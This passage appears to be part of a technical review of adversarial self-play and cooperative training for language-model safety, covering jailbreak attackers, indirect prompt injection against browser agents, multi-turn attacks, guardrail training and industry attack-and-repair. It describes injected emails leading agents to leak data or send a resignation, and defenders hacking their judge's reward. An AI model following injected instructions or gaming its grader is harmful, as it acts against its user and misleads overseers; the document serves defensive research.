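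| Qwen2.5 7B | Self-RedTeam | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AdvGame | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 42.5 | 49.0 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Self-RedTeam | 23.7 | 34.5 | 25.3 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvGame | 9.1 | 12.8 | 24.4 | 9.7 |

AdvGame resisted PAIR and TAP far better than Self-RedTeam. The two were nearly equal against GCG, and Self-RedTeam did slightly better on Qwen. AdvGame's attacker is a less independent test because the AdvGame defender trained against it.

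The attacker's success rate also depends on the number of tries. If each try had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 11.3% over ten tries would mean about 1.2% per try, and an attacker with 100 tries would succeed about 70% of the time. The true figure would probably be lower, because real tries are not independent and some requests are much harder to disguise than others. But a low success rate over ten tries doesn't guarantee safety against a persistent attacker.

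Results for the same defence also vary between research groups. Against the 7B Qwen version of Self-RedTeam, PAIR succeeded 18.5% of the time in Liu and colleagues' tests and 37.2% in Paulus and colleagues' tests. Against the undefended model, it succeeded 30.5% and 45.0% of the time, respectively. Self-RedTeam therefore reduced PAIR's success rate by a relative 39% in the first set of tests and 17% in the second.

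Published defences have often turned out weaker once researchers designed stronger attacks specifically for them. These tests also do not establish how much an adapting attacker adds, because neither group's results include a defender-only model or one trained against a fixed attacker.

### Could the defender be exploiting the judge?

A defender exploits the judge, or *hacks* its reward, when it learns to write harmful replies that the judge accepts. AdvGame's results suggest this may have happened. In the version whose judge scored replies separately, both models' rewards looked better during training, but the defender did worse on the safety tests. Paulus and colleagues caution that the two versions used different judges, so the safety tests are better evidence than the reward curves. A 7B judge also gave higher rewards than a 32B judge. The researchers suspect that the models exploited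 the smaller judge's weaknesses, but that judge may just have been more lenient.

Liu and colleagues offer three reasons to think that Self-RedTeam's gains are real. They cite the change of training judge, which improved 8 of 11 safety measures, and the adaptive attacks graded by other judges. They also say that XSTest, StrongREJECT, DAN and OR-Bench use predefined labels and do not depend on a safety classifier.

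The last reason is weaker than it sounds. A predefined label can show that a prompt is harmful, but the test still needs a way to judge whether the reply complied. Liu and colleagues mention classifiers for harmfulness and refusal when they describe their safety tests. They also cut each answer to 512 tokens before classifying it, so the classifiers would miss any harmful content after that point.

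Changing the judge can reveal errors that one classifier makes and another does not, but only human labels can reveal errors that all the classifiers share. Let $h$ be the true share of harmful replies and $s$ the share of those replies that the classifier catches. Ignoring false alarms, the measured rate is

$$m = s\,h$$

Suppose the measured rate after training is 10%. If the classifier catches 90% of harmful replies, the true rate is about 11%. If the defender has learned to write harmful replies that the classifier misses half the time, the true rate is 20%. To find $s$, people would have to label a random sample of replies, including ones the classifier passed, without knowing which model wrote them. They would need samples from before and after training, because the main concern is that training makes the classifier less accurate. None of Liu and colleagues' three reasons is based on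 such labels.

### What the attacker costs

Liu and colleagues timed self-play and defender-only training. Without the supervised examples, self-play took 2 hours 43 minutes on Llama, 47% longer than defender-only training, and 2 hours 14 minutes on the 7B Qwen model, 44% longer. Self-play needed no extra graphics memory. With the examples, the two methods took almost the same time on Llama, but self-play still took 15% longer on Qwen.

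Giving the defender-only models the same extra time might not help them much. They quickly reached near-perfect harmlessness on their fixed prompts, which left few mistakes to learn from. An attacker can keep supplying new ones, but a large collection of disguised prompts could too. WildJailbreak contains many disguised prompts, but Liu and colleagues trained only on its plain ones.

Paulus and colleagues argue that AdvGame's much larger computing budget also buys an attacker that developers can use to test other models.

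### Defences without an opponent

Some rival methods don't need an attacker to write prompts. *Latent adversarial training* (LAT) alters the model's internal activity during training to provoke harmful replies, and trains the model to respond safely anyway. *Circuit breakers* train the model to disrupt its own internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content.

The first three rows below come from Liu and colleagues, and the last three from Paulus and colleagues. All figures are percentages. Lower is better for the three attack tests, and higher is better for the rest.

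| Model and defence | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | WildJailbreak, benign compliance | XSTest, benign compliance | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Self-RedTeam | 13.8 | 19.2 | 21.3 | 90.8 | 94.8 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LAT | 2.3 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 82.4 | 0.4 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, circuit breakers | 10.5 | 31.2 | 5.0 | 89.2 | 93.6 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame | 7.4 | 6.4 | 42.0 | 69.9 | 88.0 | 32.8 |
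| Llama 3 8B, LAT | 7.0 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 68.0 | 62.0 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 7.3 | 6.9 | 1.0 | 48.4 | 82.4 | 28.2 |

LAT resisted attacks better than Self-RedTeam but refused far too many benign prompts. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it complied with only one of XSTest's 250 benign prompts. That result seems inconsistent with its 82.4% compliance on WildJailbreak's disguised benign prompts, and with the 62.0% compliance on XSTest that Paulus and colleagues found for the publicly released LAT model. The near-zero score may therefore reflect a problem with the version Liu and colleagues tested rather than with the method.

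Liu and colleagues describe the safety gains from circuit breakers as limited. This is accurate for the 7B Qwen model, where the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks did not fall. On Llama, however, circuit breakers beat Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and DAN, though not on WildJailbreak. They also kept a higher AlpacaEval 2 score, with only slightly lower compliance.

AdvGame was about as safe as LAT and circuit breakers on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. It was also more useful, scoring 41.0% on ArenaHard compared with 20.7% for LAT and 22.1% for circuit breakers. Part of that advantage could come from the fact that Paulus and colleagues trained AdvGame on a newer Llama model.

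Both games left Llama much more vulnerable to DAN than LAT or circuit breakers did. DAN's human-written prompts may use tactics that the trained attackers rarely discovered. MAGIC's attacker learned a range of strategies before the game began, and DAN attacks succeeded 5.0% of the time against its Llama defender. Wen and colleagues used a different judge and different rewards, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, the strategies an attacker starts with may matter as much as its ability to adapt.

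The defenders in all these experiments have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families date from 2024. The experiments give little basis for predicting results for much larger models. With the supervised examples, self-play's advantage on WildJailbreak was 11.6 points at 3B, 7.7 at 7B and 13.3 at 14B, which shows no clear trend. The most informative larger replication would compare training against an adapting attacker with training against a frozen one that rewrites the same seeds, then run adaptive attacks on both defenders.

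## How do these games work for agents and safety filters?

In the games described so far, the attacker writes to the defender directly, as a hostile user would. An *agent*, a language model that uses tools such as a web browser or email account, also reads text from strangers. In an *indirect prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will open while working for its user. The attack succeeds if the agent takes an action its user didn't ask for, such as forwarding private emails.

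Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't solve this problem. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, point out that even a perfectly safe chat model could follow an injected instruction, because the instruction can look legitimate. Forwarding an email, for example, is harmful only if the user didn't ask for it. The agent can't just refuse the user's task either, because that task is harmless.

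### Players, observations and rewards

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) turns this situation into a game called ARLAS. The attacker and the agent are separate models that play in BrowserGym, a simulated web environment. An episode lasts up to five rounds, and each round has the following steps.

1. The attacker reads the agent's task and the current page, then writes an injection.
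2. The training program inserts the injection at a random line of the page.
3. The agent reads the altered page, its task and some made-up private details about the user, such as a password. Nothing marks which text came from the attacker.
4. The agent takes an action, such as clicking a button or filling in a field.
5. The episode ends if the action contains any of the private details, or if the task succeeds or fails. Otherwise, the attacker writes another injection for the next page.

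Both models receive their rewards at the end.

| How the episode ends | Attacker | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks private details | +1 | −1 |
| The agent completes the task | −1 | +1 |
| The task fails or time runs out | −1 | −1 |

Wang and colleagues call this game zero-sum, but both players lose when the task fails. The payoffs in the last row give the attacker no reward for merely disrupting the agent's work and stop the agent from playing safe by doing nothing.

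These rewards also have a weakness. If the agent completes a share $s$ of its tasks and leaks in a share $\ell$ of episodes, the average rewards are

$$\bar R_{\mathrm{agt}}=2s-1,\qquad \bar R_{\mathrm{atk}}=2\ell-1$$

The agent's reward doesn't include $\ell$. An agent that completes half its tasks averages 0 whether the other half end in leaks or in harmless failures. The agent still learns to resist injections, because a leak ends the episode before the agent can finish the task. But on a task that it can't complete, a leak doesn't lower its reward. A larger penalty for leaks than for harmless failures would fix this.

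### Why keep old attackers?

Both models first imitate successful episodes from larger models, since the original models rarely succeed in either role. GRPO then trains them over 15 iterations.

If the agent always faced the newest attacker, it could forget how to resist earlier attacks. The attacker could then return to them, starting the kind of cycle described earlier. ARLAS guards against this by storing every version of the attacker. In iteration $i$, each of the agent's episodes uses a stored attacker drawn at random, so the agent maximises

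$$\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i}\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\mathrm{agt}}(\pi_{\mathrm{agt}},\pi_{\mathrm{atk}}^{\,j})\big]$$

The attacker trains only against the newest agent, so it has no reason to repeat attacks that work only on weaker, older versions.

For example, suppose the agent leaks in 5% of episodes against nine recent attackers but in 60% against one old attacker whose tricks it has forgotten how to resist. Training against only the newest attacker would show a 5% leak rate and miss the old attacker's success. Training against all ten gives an average leak rate of 10.5%, and the old attacker causes more than half of the leaks, so the agent is pushed to relearn how to resist it. The drawback is that the agent adapts more slowly to new attacks, because by iteration 15 the newest attacker appears in only about 7% of its episodes.

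This resembles fictitious play, but only the agent responds to its opponent's history, so the convergence result for fictitious play doesn't carry over.

### ARLAS's results

Wang and colleagues compared several ways of training the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. One version trained on tasks without attacks. Another trained against a frozen attacker that refined its injections through evolutionary search. They also adapted SPAG, an earlier adversarial method for text games. The BrowserGym tests used unseen tasks. According to *SafeEvolve* (2026), AgentDojo, a separate benchmark, tests whether an agent ignores injected instructions and still completes its user's task. All figures are percentages.

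| Training | Leaks, ARLAS's attacker | Leaks, average of four attackers | Tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDojo tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 19 | 38 | 6.3 | 24.4 |
| Tasks only | 48 | 19 | 59 | 8.0 | 21.4 |
| SPAG | 45 | 16 | 50 | 5.4 | 26.2 |
| Frozen attacker | 39 | 15 | 57 | 6.5 | 25.7 |
| ARLAS without stored attackers | 41 | 15 | 55 | 6.6 | 23.5 |
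| ARLAS | 34 | 12 | 56 | 5.4 | 25.8 |

ARLAS produced the safest agent on BrowserGym, but its strongest attacker still got private details in about a third of episodes. Co-training without stored attackers did no better than training against the frozen attacker, so the population of stored attackers seems to matter more than adaptation alone. The population also appears to have strengthened the attacker, which may be because an agent that retains its old defences forces the attacker to find better attacks. The full method's attacker succeeded against the untrained agent 55% of the time, compared with 11% for the attacker trained without a population.

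ARLAS's gains outside BrowserGym were small. On AgentDojo, it reduced attack success by less than one percentage point, and SPAG did equally well. On BrowserGym, ARLAS also completed more tasks than the original model, but so did a model trained on tasks alone.

Results for Qwen3 14B were weaker still. The final attacker succeeded 12% of the time against the original Qwen agent and 17% against the fully trained one. The original model already resisted most injections, which left fewer failures to learn from, but this doesn't explain why the trained agent did worse.

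*AdvSim2Real* (2026) builds on ARLAS but stores old attacks instead of old attackers, then replays them to see how the current agent responds. It also changes the reward so that the attacker earns it only if an injection makes the agent fail a task it completed on a clean copy of the page. This separates the effect of the attack from the agent's ordinary mistakes, but it also counts disrupting the task as a success, which ARLAS does not do.

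### Attacks over several turns

A chat attack can also build over several messages. Self-RedTeam's defenders, trained only on single exchanges, remained vulnerable to such attacks. *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the attacker-defender game to conversations of up to five turns. The attacker receives its goal and the conversation so far, while the defender receives only the conversation, in which each message may look harmless.

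Judging each reply separately would miss the problem, because an innocent-looking reply in the second turn can make a harmful one in the fifth more likely. MTSA therefore judges a reply by how the conversation ends. From the same point in a conversation $s$, the defender writes two alternative replies, $r$ and $r'$, and each conversation continues to its end. If $R$ and $R'$ are the final rewards, the defender minimises

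$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(r\mid s)}{\pi_t(r\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(r'\mid s)}{\pi_t(r'\mid s)}\right]-(R-R')\right)^2$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the current defender, $\pi_{t+1}$ is the updated one, and $\eta$ controls the size of the update. If the two conversations end with rewards of 0.9 and 0.2 and $\eta=1$, the loss is zero when the odds of choosing $r$ over $r'$ have roughly doubled. The final reward combines safety and helpfulness. The estimate is noisy because one continuation may end well or badly by chance.

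The attacker learns from pairs of its own messages with the DPO loss, and is rewarded for varying its attacks as well as for eliciting harmful replies. Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter attacker for three rounds against Zephyr and Llama 2 models of the same size. They tested each version on 200 harmful requests against six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Its average success rate rose from 58.1% after the first round to 63.9% after the third, compared with 53.4% for the best earlier method. The attacks transferred to models that took no part in training. They also report that the defender became safer in both single exchanges and longer conversations without refusing more harmless requests. But three rounds give the attacker and defender few chances to adapt to each other.

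### Groups of agents

When several agents share a task, one agent can pass a harmful instruction to another, or they can divide a harmful job into steps that each look harmless. *AdvEvo-MARL* (2025) trains the agents themselves to resist such attacks. It argues that an agent checking only its own instructions can't recognise danger spread across the group, and that an outside guard adds overhead and leaves the whole system exposed if the guard fails.

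The attackers first learn known strategies from examples, as in MAGIC, and then train together with the defenders. Agents in the same role share a baseline, which the algorithm subtracts from a reward to calculate an advantage. Sharing a baseline reduces noise in the updates and encourages them to learn consistent behaviour. It also makes an individual agent's contribution harder to identify if its teammates cause most of the change in reward.

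### Training a safety filter

Developers can also use the game to train a *guardrail*, a small classifier that checks prompts and replies for harmful content. The guardrail only labels text, so its training doesn't have to keep a chatbot's answers useful. It can still raise false alarms by flagging harmless text, which is the equivalent of over-refusal in a chatbot.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, train a guardrail called DuoGuard against a generator. The generator rewrites labelled examples in English, French, German or Spanish and tries to make the classifier mislabel them. With $y$ as the correct label and $\tilde x$ as the rewritten text, the game is

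$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim p_\phi}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p_\phi\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

The classifier $p_\theta$ lowers the first term by assigning a high probability to the correct label, and the generator $p_\phi$ raises it. The loss is 0.11 when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and 2.30 when it gives it 10%.

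Deng and colleagues prove that these updates converge to a Nash equilibrium for a suitable value of $\beta$. The proof assumes that the players can choose any probability distribution, whereas real networks have limited capacity and train on samples. It also assumes that the rewritten text keeps its original label. Otherwise, the generator could win by turning a harmful request into a harmless one, the same problem that Self-RedTeam's faithfulness reward addresses. DuoGuard uses separate instructions for safe and unsafe examples, along with filtering and self-checking by the generator.

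Each round adds the rewritten examples that fooled the classifier to the training data, then retrains the classifier from scratch. The generator learns through DPO to prefer successful examples to failed ones. Old examples stay in the dataset, which helps prevent forgetting without storing old generators.

Deng and colleagues measure performance with the F1 score, which is high only when a classifier catches most harmful text and raises few false alarms. The 0.5-billion-parameter DuoGuard averaged 74.9 on six English tests, compared with 63.4 for the 8-billion-parameter LlamaGuard 3. LlamaGuard 3 did better on two of the six, scoring 88.4 to DuoGuard's 82.3 on XSTest and 79.0 to 70.8 on OpenAI's moderation test. DuoGuard was also about 3.6 times as fast, at 16 milliseconds per input.

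It is hard to tell how much the game contributed, because DuoGuard started with about two million labelled examples and LlamaGuard 3 trained on different data. The first round of synthetic examples improved results in French, German and Spanish. But 81% of the original examples were in English, while about 87% of the new ones were in the other three languages, so ordinary translations might have helped too. A fair control would add the same number of examples in each language without selecting those the classifier got wrong.

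### What laboratories do

Many developers use successful attacks on a finished model to train the next one, instead of co-training attacker and defender. *PIPETTE* (2026), for example, trains an attacker with reinforcement learning against a fixed agent, then uses the resulting injections for adversarial training.

Google DeepMind used attack and repair to train Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues ran several automated attacks on realistic tool-use conversations and kept thousands of successful injections. They generated safe replies by warning the model not to reveal private information, then removed any reply that still followed the injection. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples and also used the attacks in reinforcement learning.

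They then attacked the new model with methods that adapt to it. TAP and actor-critic produce readable text, while beam search produces strings of unusual tokens. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table shows attack success rates in percent, first for Gemini 2.0 and then for Gemini 2.5.

| Attack | Email | Calendar |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 → 53.6 | 100 → 94.6 |
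| Actor-critic | 66.2 → 40.8 | 96.8 → 59.6 |
| Beam search | 74.8 → 4.2 | 98.6 → 0 |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the fall in percentage points. The average rate fell by 53% in relative terms. The two models differ in much more than adversarial training, so the training may not account for the whole change.

Gemini 2.5 looked much more secure when tested with old attacks. Injections designed for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model and only 18% against Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the new model's security if they had run only this test. This supports Liu and colleagues' objection to sequential training. In the calendar scenario, a simple warning in the prompt reduced TAP's success rate more than training did. With the warning, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against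 Gemini 2.5.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a faster version of attack and repair for its browser agent. OpenAI trained an attacker with reinforcement learning and let it test each injection in a simulator before submitting it. The simulator returned the agent's actions and private reasoning, which outside attackers can't see. In one case, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an injected email led the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive. OpenAI trained an updated agent on newly found attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It didn't publish attack success rates from before and after the update, and it says prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

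OpenAI later used co-training to build a stronger attacker. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks from people, prompted models and real use are too few, so a defender can learn their patterns and remain vulnerable to new attacks. The GPT-Red attacker trains against several defenders that learn at the same time. It can change one tool response or a small set of unprotected files, and query the defender before submitting its final attack. It earns a reward if the attack is valid and achieves its goal. The defenders earn rewards for resisting the attack and completing their original tasks.

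GPT-Red trains against a population of defenders to keep its attacks varied. With a single defender, it often settled on a narrow kind of attack, while several defenders with different weaknesses encouraged it to probe each one. An attacker trained against a fixed defender also produced narrower attacks that were less effective against other models.

Wallace and colleagues provide some of the evidence about adaptation that the chat experiments lacked. They ran smaller experiments on direct prompt injection, where the attack comes in the conversation. Defenders became more robust when they trained against a learning attacker than against a frozen one, even when the frozen attacker could query the defender. However, the frozen attackers were ordinary prompted models, so part of the benefit may come from the attacker's having been trained at all rather than from its continued adaptation.

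OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a production model released in 2026. Wallace and colleagues don't say that GPT-Red learned from GPT-5.6 during that run, so this stage looks more like attack and repair with a co-trained attacker. OpenAI had used earlier versions of the attacker in the same way since GPT-5.2.

When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a public red-teaming competition, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. After a person corrected one grading error, GPT-5.6 also scored 100% against the human-written attacks from that competition. But those attacks were a fixed list, and Gemini's results show that such a list can be misleading. On harder tests with held-out attacks and scenarios, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attempts, depending on the kind of attack.

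## Can two models be trained to answer safely together?

All the games so far reward at least one model for making another fail. WaltzRL, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, instead has two language models work together, with no attacker. One drafts a reply, and the other, the adviser, suggests changes if it finds a fault. The user may therefore still get a useful answer, whereas a guardrail would only flag the text.

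Each exchange has four steps.

1. The drafting model answers the user's prompt.
2. The adviser reads the prompt and the draft. It writes out its reasoning and then gives two yes-or-no labels: whether the draft is unsafe, and whether it refuses a harmless request.
3. If both labels are "no", the user receives the draft.
4. Otherwise, the adviser's written advice goes to the drafting model, without the reasoning or the labels. The drafting model writes a revision, which the user receives.

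The design allows several rounds of advice, but Zhang and colleagues had enough computing power to test only one.

### Rewarding improvement

The drafting model's score $R(c)$ for a reply $c$ is 1 if the reply is safe and not an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. WildGuard, the classifier that also judged Self-RedTeam, labels whether a reply is harmful and whether it is a refusal. Whether the prompt is harmful is determined by the dataset it comes from. A flat refusal of a harmful prompt scores 1, the same as a safe, useful reply.

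The adviser's reward combines three terms:

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}=\alpha\,\big[R(c_1)-R(c_0)\big]\,L+\lambda L+\gamma F$$

Here $c_0$ is the draft and $c_1$ is the revision. $L$ is 1 if both of the adviser's labels match the judge's, and $F$ is 1 if its output follows the required format. The weights are $\alpha=0.65$, $\lambda=0.25$ and $\gamma=0.1$. If there is no revision, the improvement in brackets counts as zero.

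It might seem simpler to reward the adviser for the quality of the final reply. For any given draft, the two rewards favour the same advice. The draft already exists when the adviser reads it, so $R(c_0)$ is a constant, and subtracting a constant does not change which advice scores highest:

$$\arg\max_f\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(c_{\mathrm{final}})\big]=\arg\max_f\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(c_{\mathrm{final}})-R(c_0)\big]$$

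The subtraction, a simple form of credit assignment, matters because WaltzRL trains with REINFORCE++, which compares each reward with the average over a batch of different prompts. Suppose half the drafts are already good and stay good after the adviser's unnecessary comments, while its advice fixes 60% of the other half. If the reward were the final score, the unnecessary comments would get 1 each and the useful advice would average 0.6. The batch average would be 0.8, so training would reinforce the unnecessary comments and discourage the useful advice. When the reward is the improvement, the unnecessary comments get 0 and the useful advice averages 0.6. The batch average is then 0.3, so training reinforces the useful advice instead.

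The drafting model's reward depends only on the quality of the text it writes, so training does not encourage it to write bad drafts for the adviser to repair.

### Two worked examples

In one of Zhang and colleagues' transcripts, a user asks about legitimate ways to disguise the source of income, and the drafting model refuses. The adviser labels this an over-refusal and suggests discussing blind trusts and offshore accounts in general terms. The revision does so and recommends consulting a professional. If the judge agrees with the adviser, the draft scores 0 and the revision scores 1. With all three terms active, the adviser's reward is $0.65\times(1-0)\times1+0.25+0.1=1$.

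In another transcript, the user asks for password-cracking code and presents the request as a fictional training exercise. The draft supplies the code. The adviser labels it unsafe and suggests historical context instead. The revision covers the history of the technique and how to defend against it. The improvement is again $1-0$, so the adviser earns 1. The revision also describes a 2009 attack by hackers known as "forum member". This looks invented, but neither model's reward depends on accuracy.

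The adviser's reward changes when the advice fails or the labels are wrong. Training has two stages, and the second sets $\lambda$ to zero. The table covers only adviser outputs that follow the required format.

| Draft | Adviser's labels | Revision | Reward, stage 1 | Reward, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a harmless request | Over-refusal | Safe answer | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Refuses a harmless request | Over-refusal | Refuses again | 0.35 | 0.10 |
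| Refuses a harmless request | No fault | None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Unsafe | Over-refusal | Safe | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Good | No fault | None | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Good | Unsafe | Refuses a harmless request | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Zhang and colleagues intended to penalise advice that makes a reply worse, and the improvement in the last row is −1. But a good draft is revised only if the adviser has mislabelled it, which makes $L$ zero and cancels the penalty. In stage 1, the adviser still loses the 0.25 for correct labels. In stage 2, it earns 0.10 whether it passes a good draft or gives advice that makes it worse. Flagging a bad draft can earn 0.75, so the reward favours giving advice when the adviser is unsure.

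### Training in two stages

Both models start as copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The training prompts are 10,000 attacks from WildJailbreak and 10,000 harmless but sensitive-sounding requests from OR-Bench. Each training stage uses half of each set.

In stage 1, the drafting model stays frozen while the adviser learns the format, the labels and how to give useful advice. The adviser needs this practice early because the drafting model will later make fewer mistakes. At that point, an adviser that still received a separate reward for correct labels could get most of that reward by passing every draft. Stage 2 therefore drops the reward and trains both models at every step.

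During stage 2, each drafting-model update uses either a first draft or a revision, chosen at random, because the model has to learn both to answer well without help and to use advice. Training only on first drafts gave the same average attack success rate as mixing the two, 3.7%, but raised over-refusal from 7.6% to 8.6%. Training only on revisions raised attack success to 5.8% and over-refusal to 9.2%.

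Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of the adviser's reward with the drafting model frozen. With each version, the advice improved more replies than it worsened. The full reward produced the most accurate labels, but dropping the separate label reward made the advice slightly more useful. Removing the $L$ in the first term as well made the labels much less reliable. They therefore used the full reward in stage 1 and dropped only the separate label reward in stage 2.

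### Results against other defences

The table gives attack success rates on three sets of harmful prompts and over-refusal rates on two sets of harmless ones. All figures are percentages, and lower is better. FORTRESS covers risks to national security and public safety. Llama Guard 4, a separate safety classifier, turns any exchange it flags into a refusal.

| Method | WildJailbreak attacks | FORTRESS attacks | StrongREJECT attacks | OR-Bench refusals | FORTRESS refusals |
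|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.0 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 45.3 | 6.0 |
| Original model, with Llama Guard | 16.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 48.7 | 11.0 |
| One model, trained alone | 13.2 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 11.9 | 5.2 |
| One model, trained alone, with Llama Guard | 7.3 | 8.4 | 0.3 | 20.7 | 9.2 |
| Untrained pair | 19.4 | 17.0 | 3.8 | 18.3 | 7.0 |
| Original model, told its true fault | 10.6 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 28.2 | 5.0 |
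| WaltzRL | 4.6 | 6.2 | 0.3 | 9.9 | 5.4 |

The model trained alone, with the drafting model's reward but no adviser, achieved 94% of WaltzRL's reduction in OR-Bench refusals, 75% of its reduction in successful WildJailbreak attacks, and about half of its reduction in successful FORTRESS attacks. The cooperative method's main added benefit is therefore safety, while ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for nearly all of the fall in over-refusal.

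Llama Guard brought the single model's attack success rates fairly close to WaltzRL's, but it raised refusals on OR-Bench to 20.7%, twice WaltzRL's rate. This comparison is the best evidence for revising replies instead of blocking them.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the adviser's explanations matter. They gave the original model a standard sentence, based on the judge's labels, telling it to avoid unsafe content or to stop refusing. WaltzRL did much better, but it also trained the drafting model, so that comparison does not isolate the value of detailed advice. The untrained pair is a fairer comparison because its drafting model is untrained too. On OR-Bench, the drafting model refused 18.3% of requests with detailed advice, compared with 28.2% with the standard sentence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model needs a reason to answer a request that looks risky. But the standard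 sentence worked better on attacks.

These rates aren't directly comparable with those of the attacker-defender methods, in whose evaluations the same original Llama model had WildJailbreak attack success rates of 58.6% to 67.5%.

WaltzRL had little effect on general ability, although its training included no ordinary helpfulness prompts. Accuracy rose from 68.0% to 68.1% on MMLU and fell from 34.8% to 33.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 37.2% to 35.9% after training, and to 35.3% with the adviser switched on.

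### Does joint training matter?

Removing stage 2 leaves a trained adviser with an untrained drafting model. Together with the earlier results, this gives five of the possible combinations.

| Drafting model | Adviser | WildJailbreak attacks | OR-Bench refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 39.0 | 45.3 |
| Trained alone | None | 13.2 | 11.9 |
| Untrained | Untrained | 19.4 | 18.3 |
| Untrained | Trained in stage 1 | 11.7 | 35.1 |
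| Trained in stage 2 | Trained in both stages | 4.6 | 9.9 |

Stage 1 alone made the pair safer but nearly doubled its refusals on OR-Bench compared with the untrained pair. The adviser flagged only 29.9% of OR-Bench drafts, although the original model refuses 45.3% of those requests, so the adviser must have passed many refusals without comment.

The drafting model seems to have been the main obstacle to safe replies on attacks. When told every time that its draft was unsafe, the original model still gave unsafe final replies to 10.6% of WildJailbreak prompts. With the stage 1 adviser, the rate was 11.7%, so a better adviser could have lowered it only slightly until the drafting model learned to use advice. Stage 2 trains it to do this.

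But removing stage 2 also removes half the training prompts and all of the drafting model's training, so the ablation does not show that the models need to learn at the same time. None of the ablations trains the drafting model with a frozen adviser. If that setup performed as well as WaltzRL, developers could train the models one after the other.

The adviser did not clearly improve in stage 2. Its labels were correct for 70.1% of WildJailbreak drafts and 60.6% of OR-Bench drafts, compared with 71.4% and 58.3% before. It also flagged 43.1% of OR-Bench drafts, up from 29.9%, although the drafting model's first answers had improved. If those answers were refusals about as often as the single trained model's, most of the flags were false alarms, which the stage 2 reward doesn't penalise. The pair's low refusal rate suggests that the needless advice mostly wasted time.

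### Agreeing on the goal before the work starts

WaltzRL takes for granted that everyone wants the same thing from a reply. Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht (2025), in *ARCANE*, apply cooperation to tasks where one model has to find out what a particular person wants. A *stakeholder* has preferences that the other models can't see. A *manager* model asks the stakeholder questions and then writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A *worker* model receives the rubric with the task and produces the output. The score of an output $y$ under the rubric is

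$$\hat u(y)=\sum_j w_j\,v_j(y)$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $v_j$ is a score between 0 and 1 from a program or a language-model judge. Suppose a report has to contain correct totals (weight 0.5), cite its sources (0.3) and fit on two pages (0.2). A report with correct totals and half its sources that runs to three pages scores $0.5+0.15+0=0.65$. People can read such a rubric and change the weights without retraining anything.

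ARCANE trains only the manager, which first learns to imitate synthetic conversations and rubrics. In the second phase, the manager writes a group of rubrics for the same task, the worker produces an output from each, and the stakeholder's true score for that output becomes the rubric's reward. The algorithm, group sequence policy optimisation, works like GRPO but compares the probabilities of whole texts instead of single tokens. Because every rubric in a group is for the same task, subtracting the group's average reward removes the effect of task difficulty. ARCANE can therefore reward final quality directly, without comparing a draft with a revision as WaltzRL does.

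The manager also pays a penalty for asking too much:

$$C=\frac{\log(1+0.1\,n_{\mathrm{easy}}+0.5\,n_{\mathrm{medium}}+n_{\mathrm{hard}})}{\log 16}$$

One hard question costs 0.25, three cost 0.5 and fifteen cost 1, so each extra question adds less than the one before.

Masters and colleagues used 219 office tasks from the GDPVal benchmark, such as preparing spreadsheets and documents, and held out 44 for testing. Experts wrote a reference rubric for each task, and a simulated stakeholder answered the manager's questions. The table shows average scores out of 1 under the reference rubrics, first for a single output and then for the output the manager ranked highest of eight.

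| Source of the rubric | One output | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Manager after imitation | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Manager after reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Expert's reference rubric | 0.70 | 0.81 |

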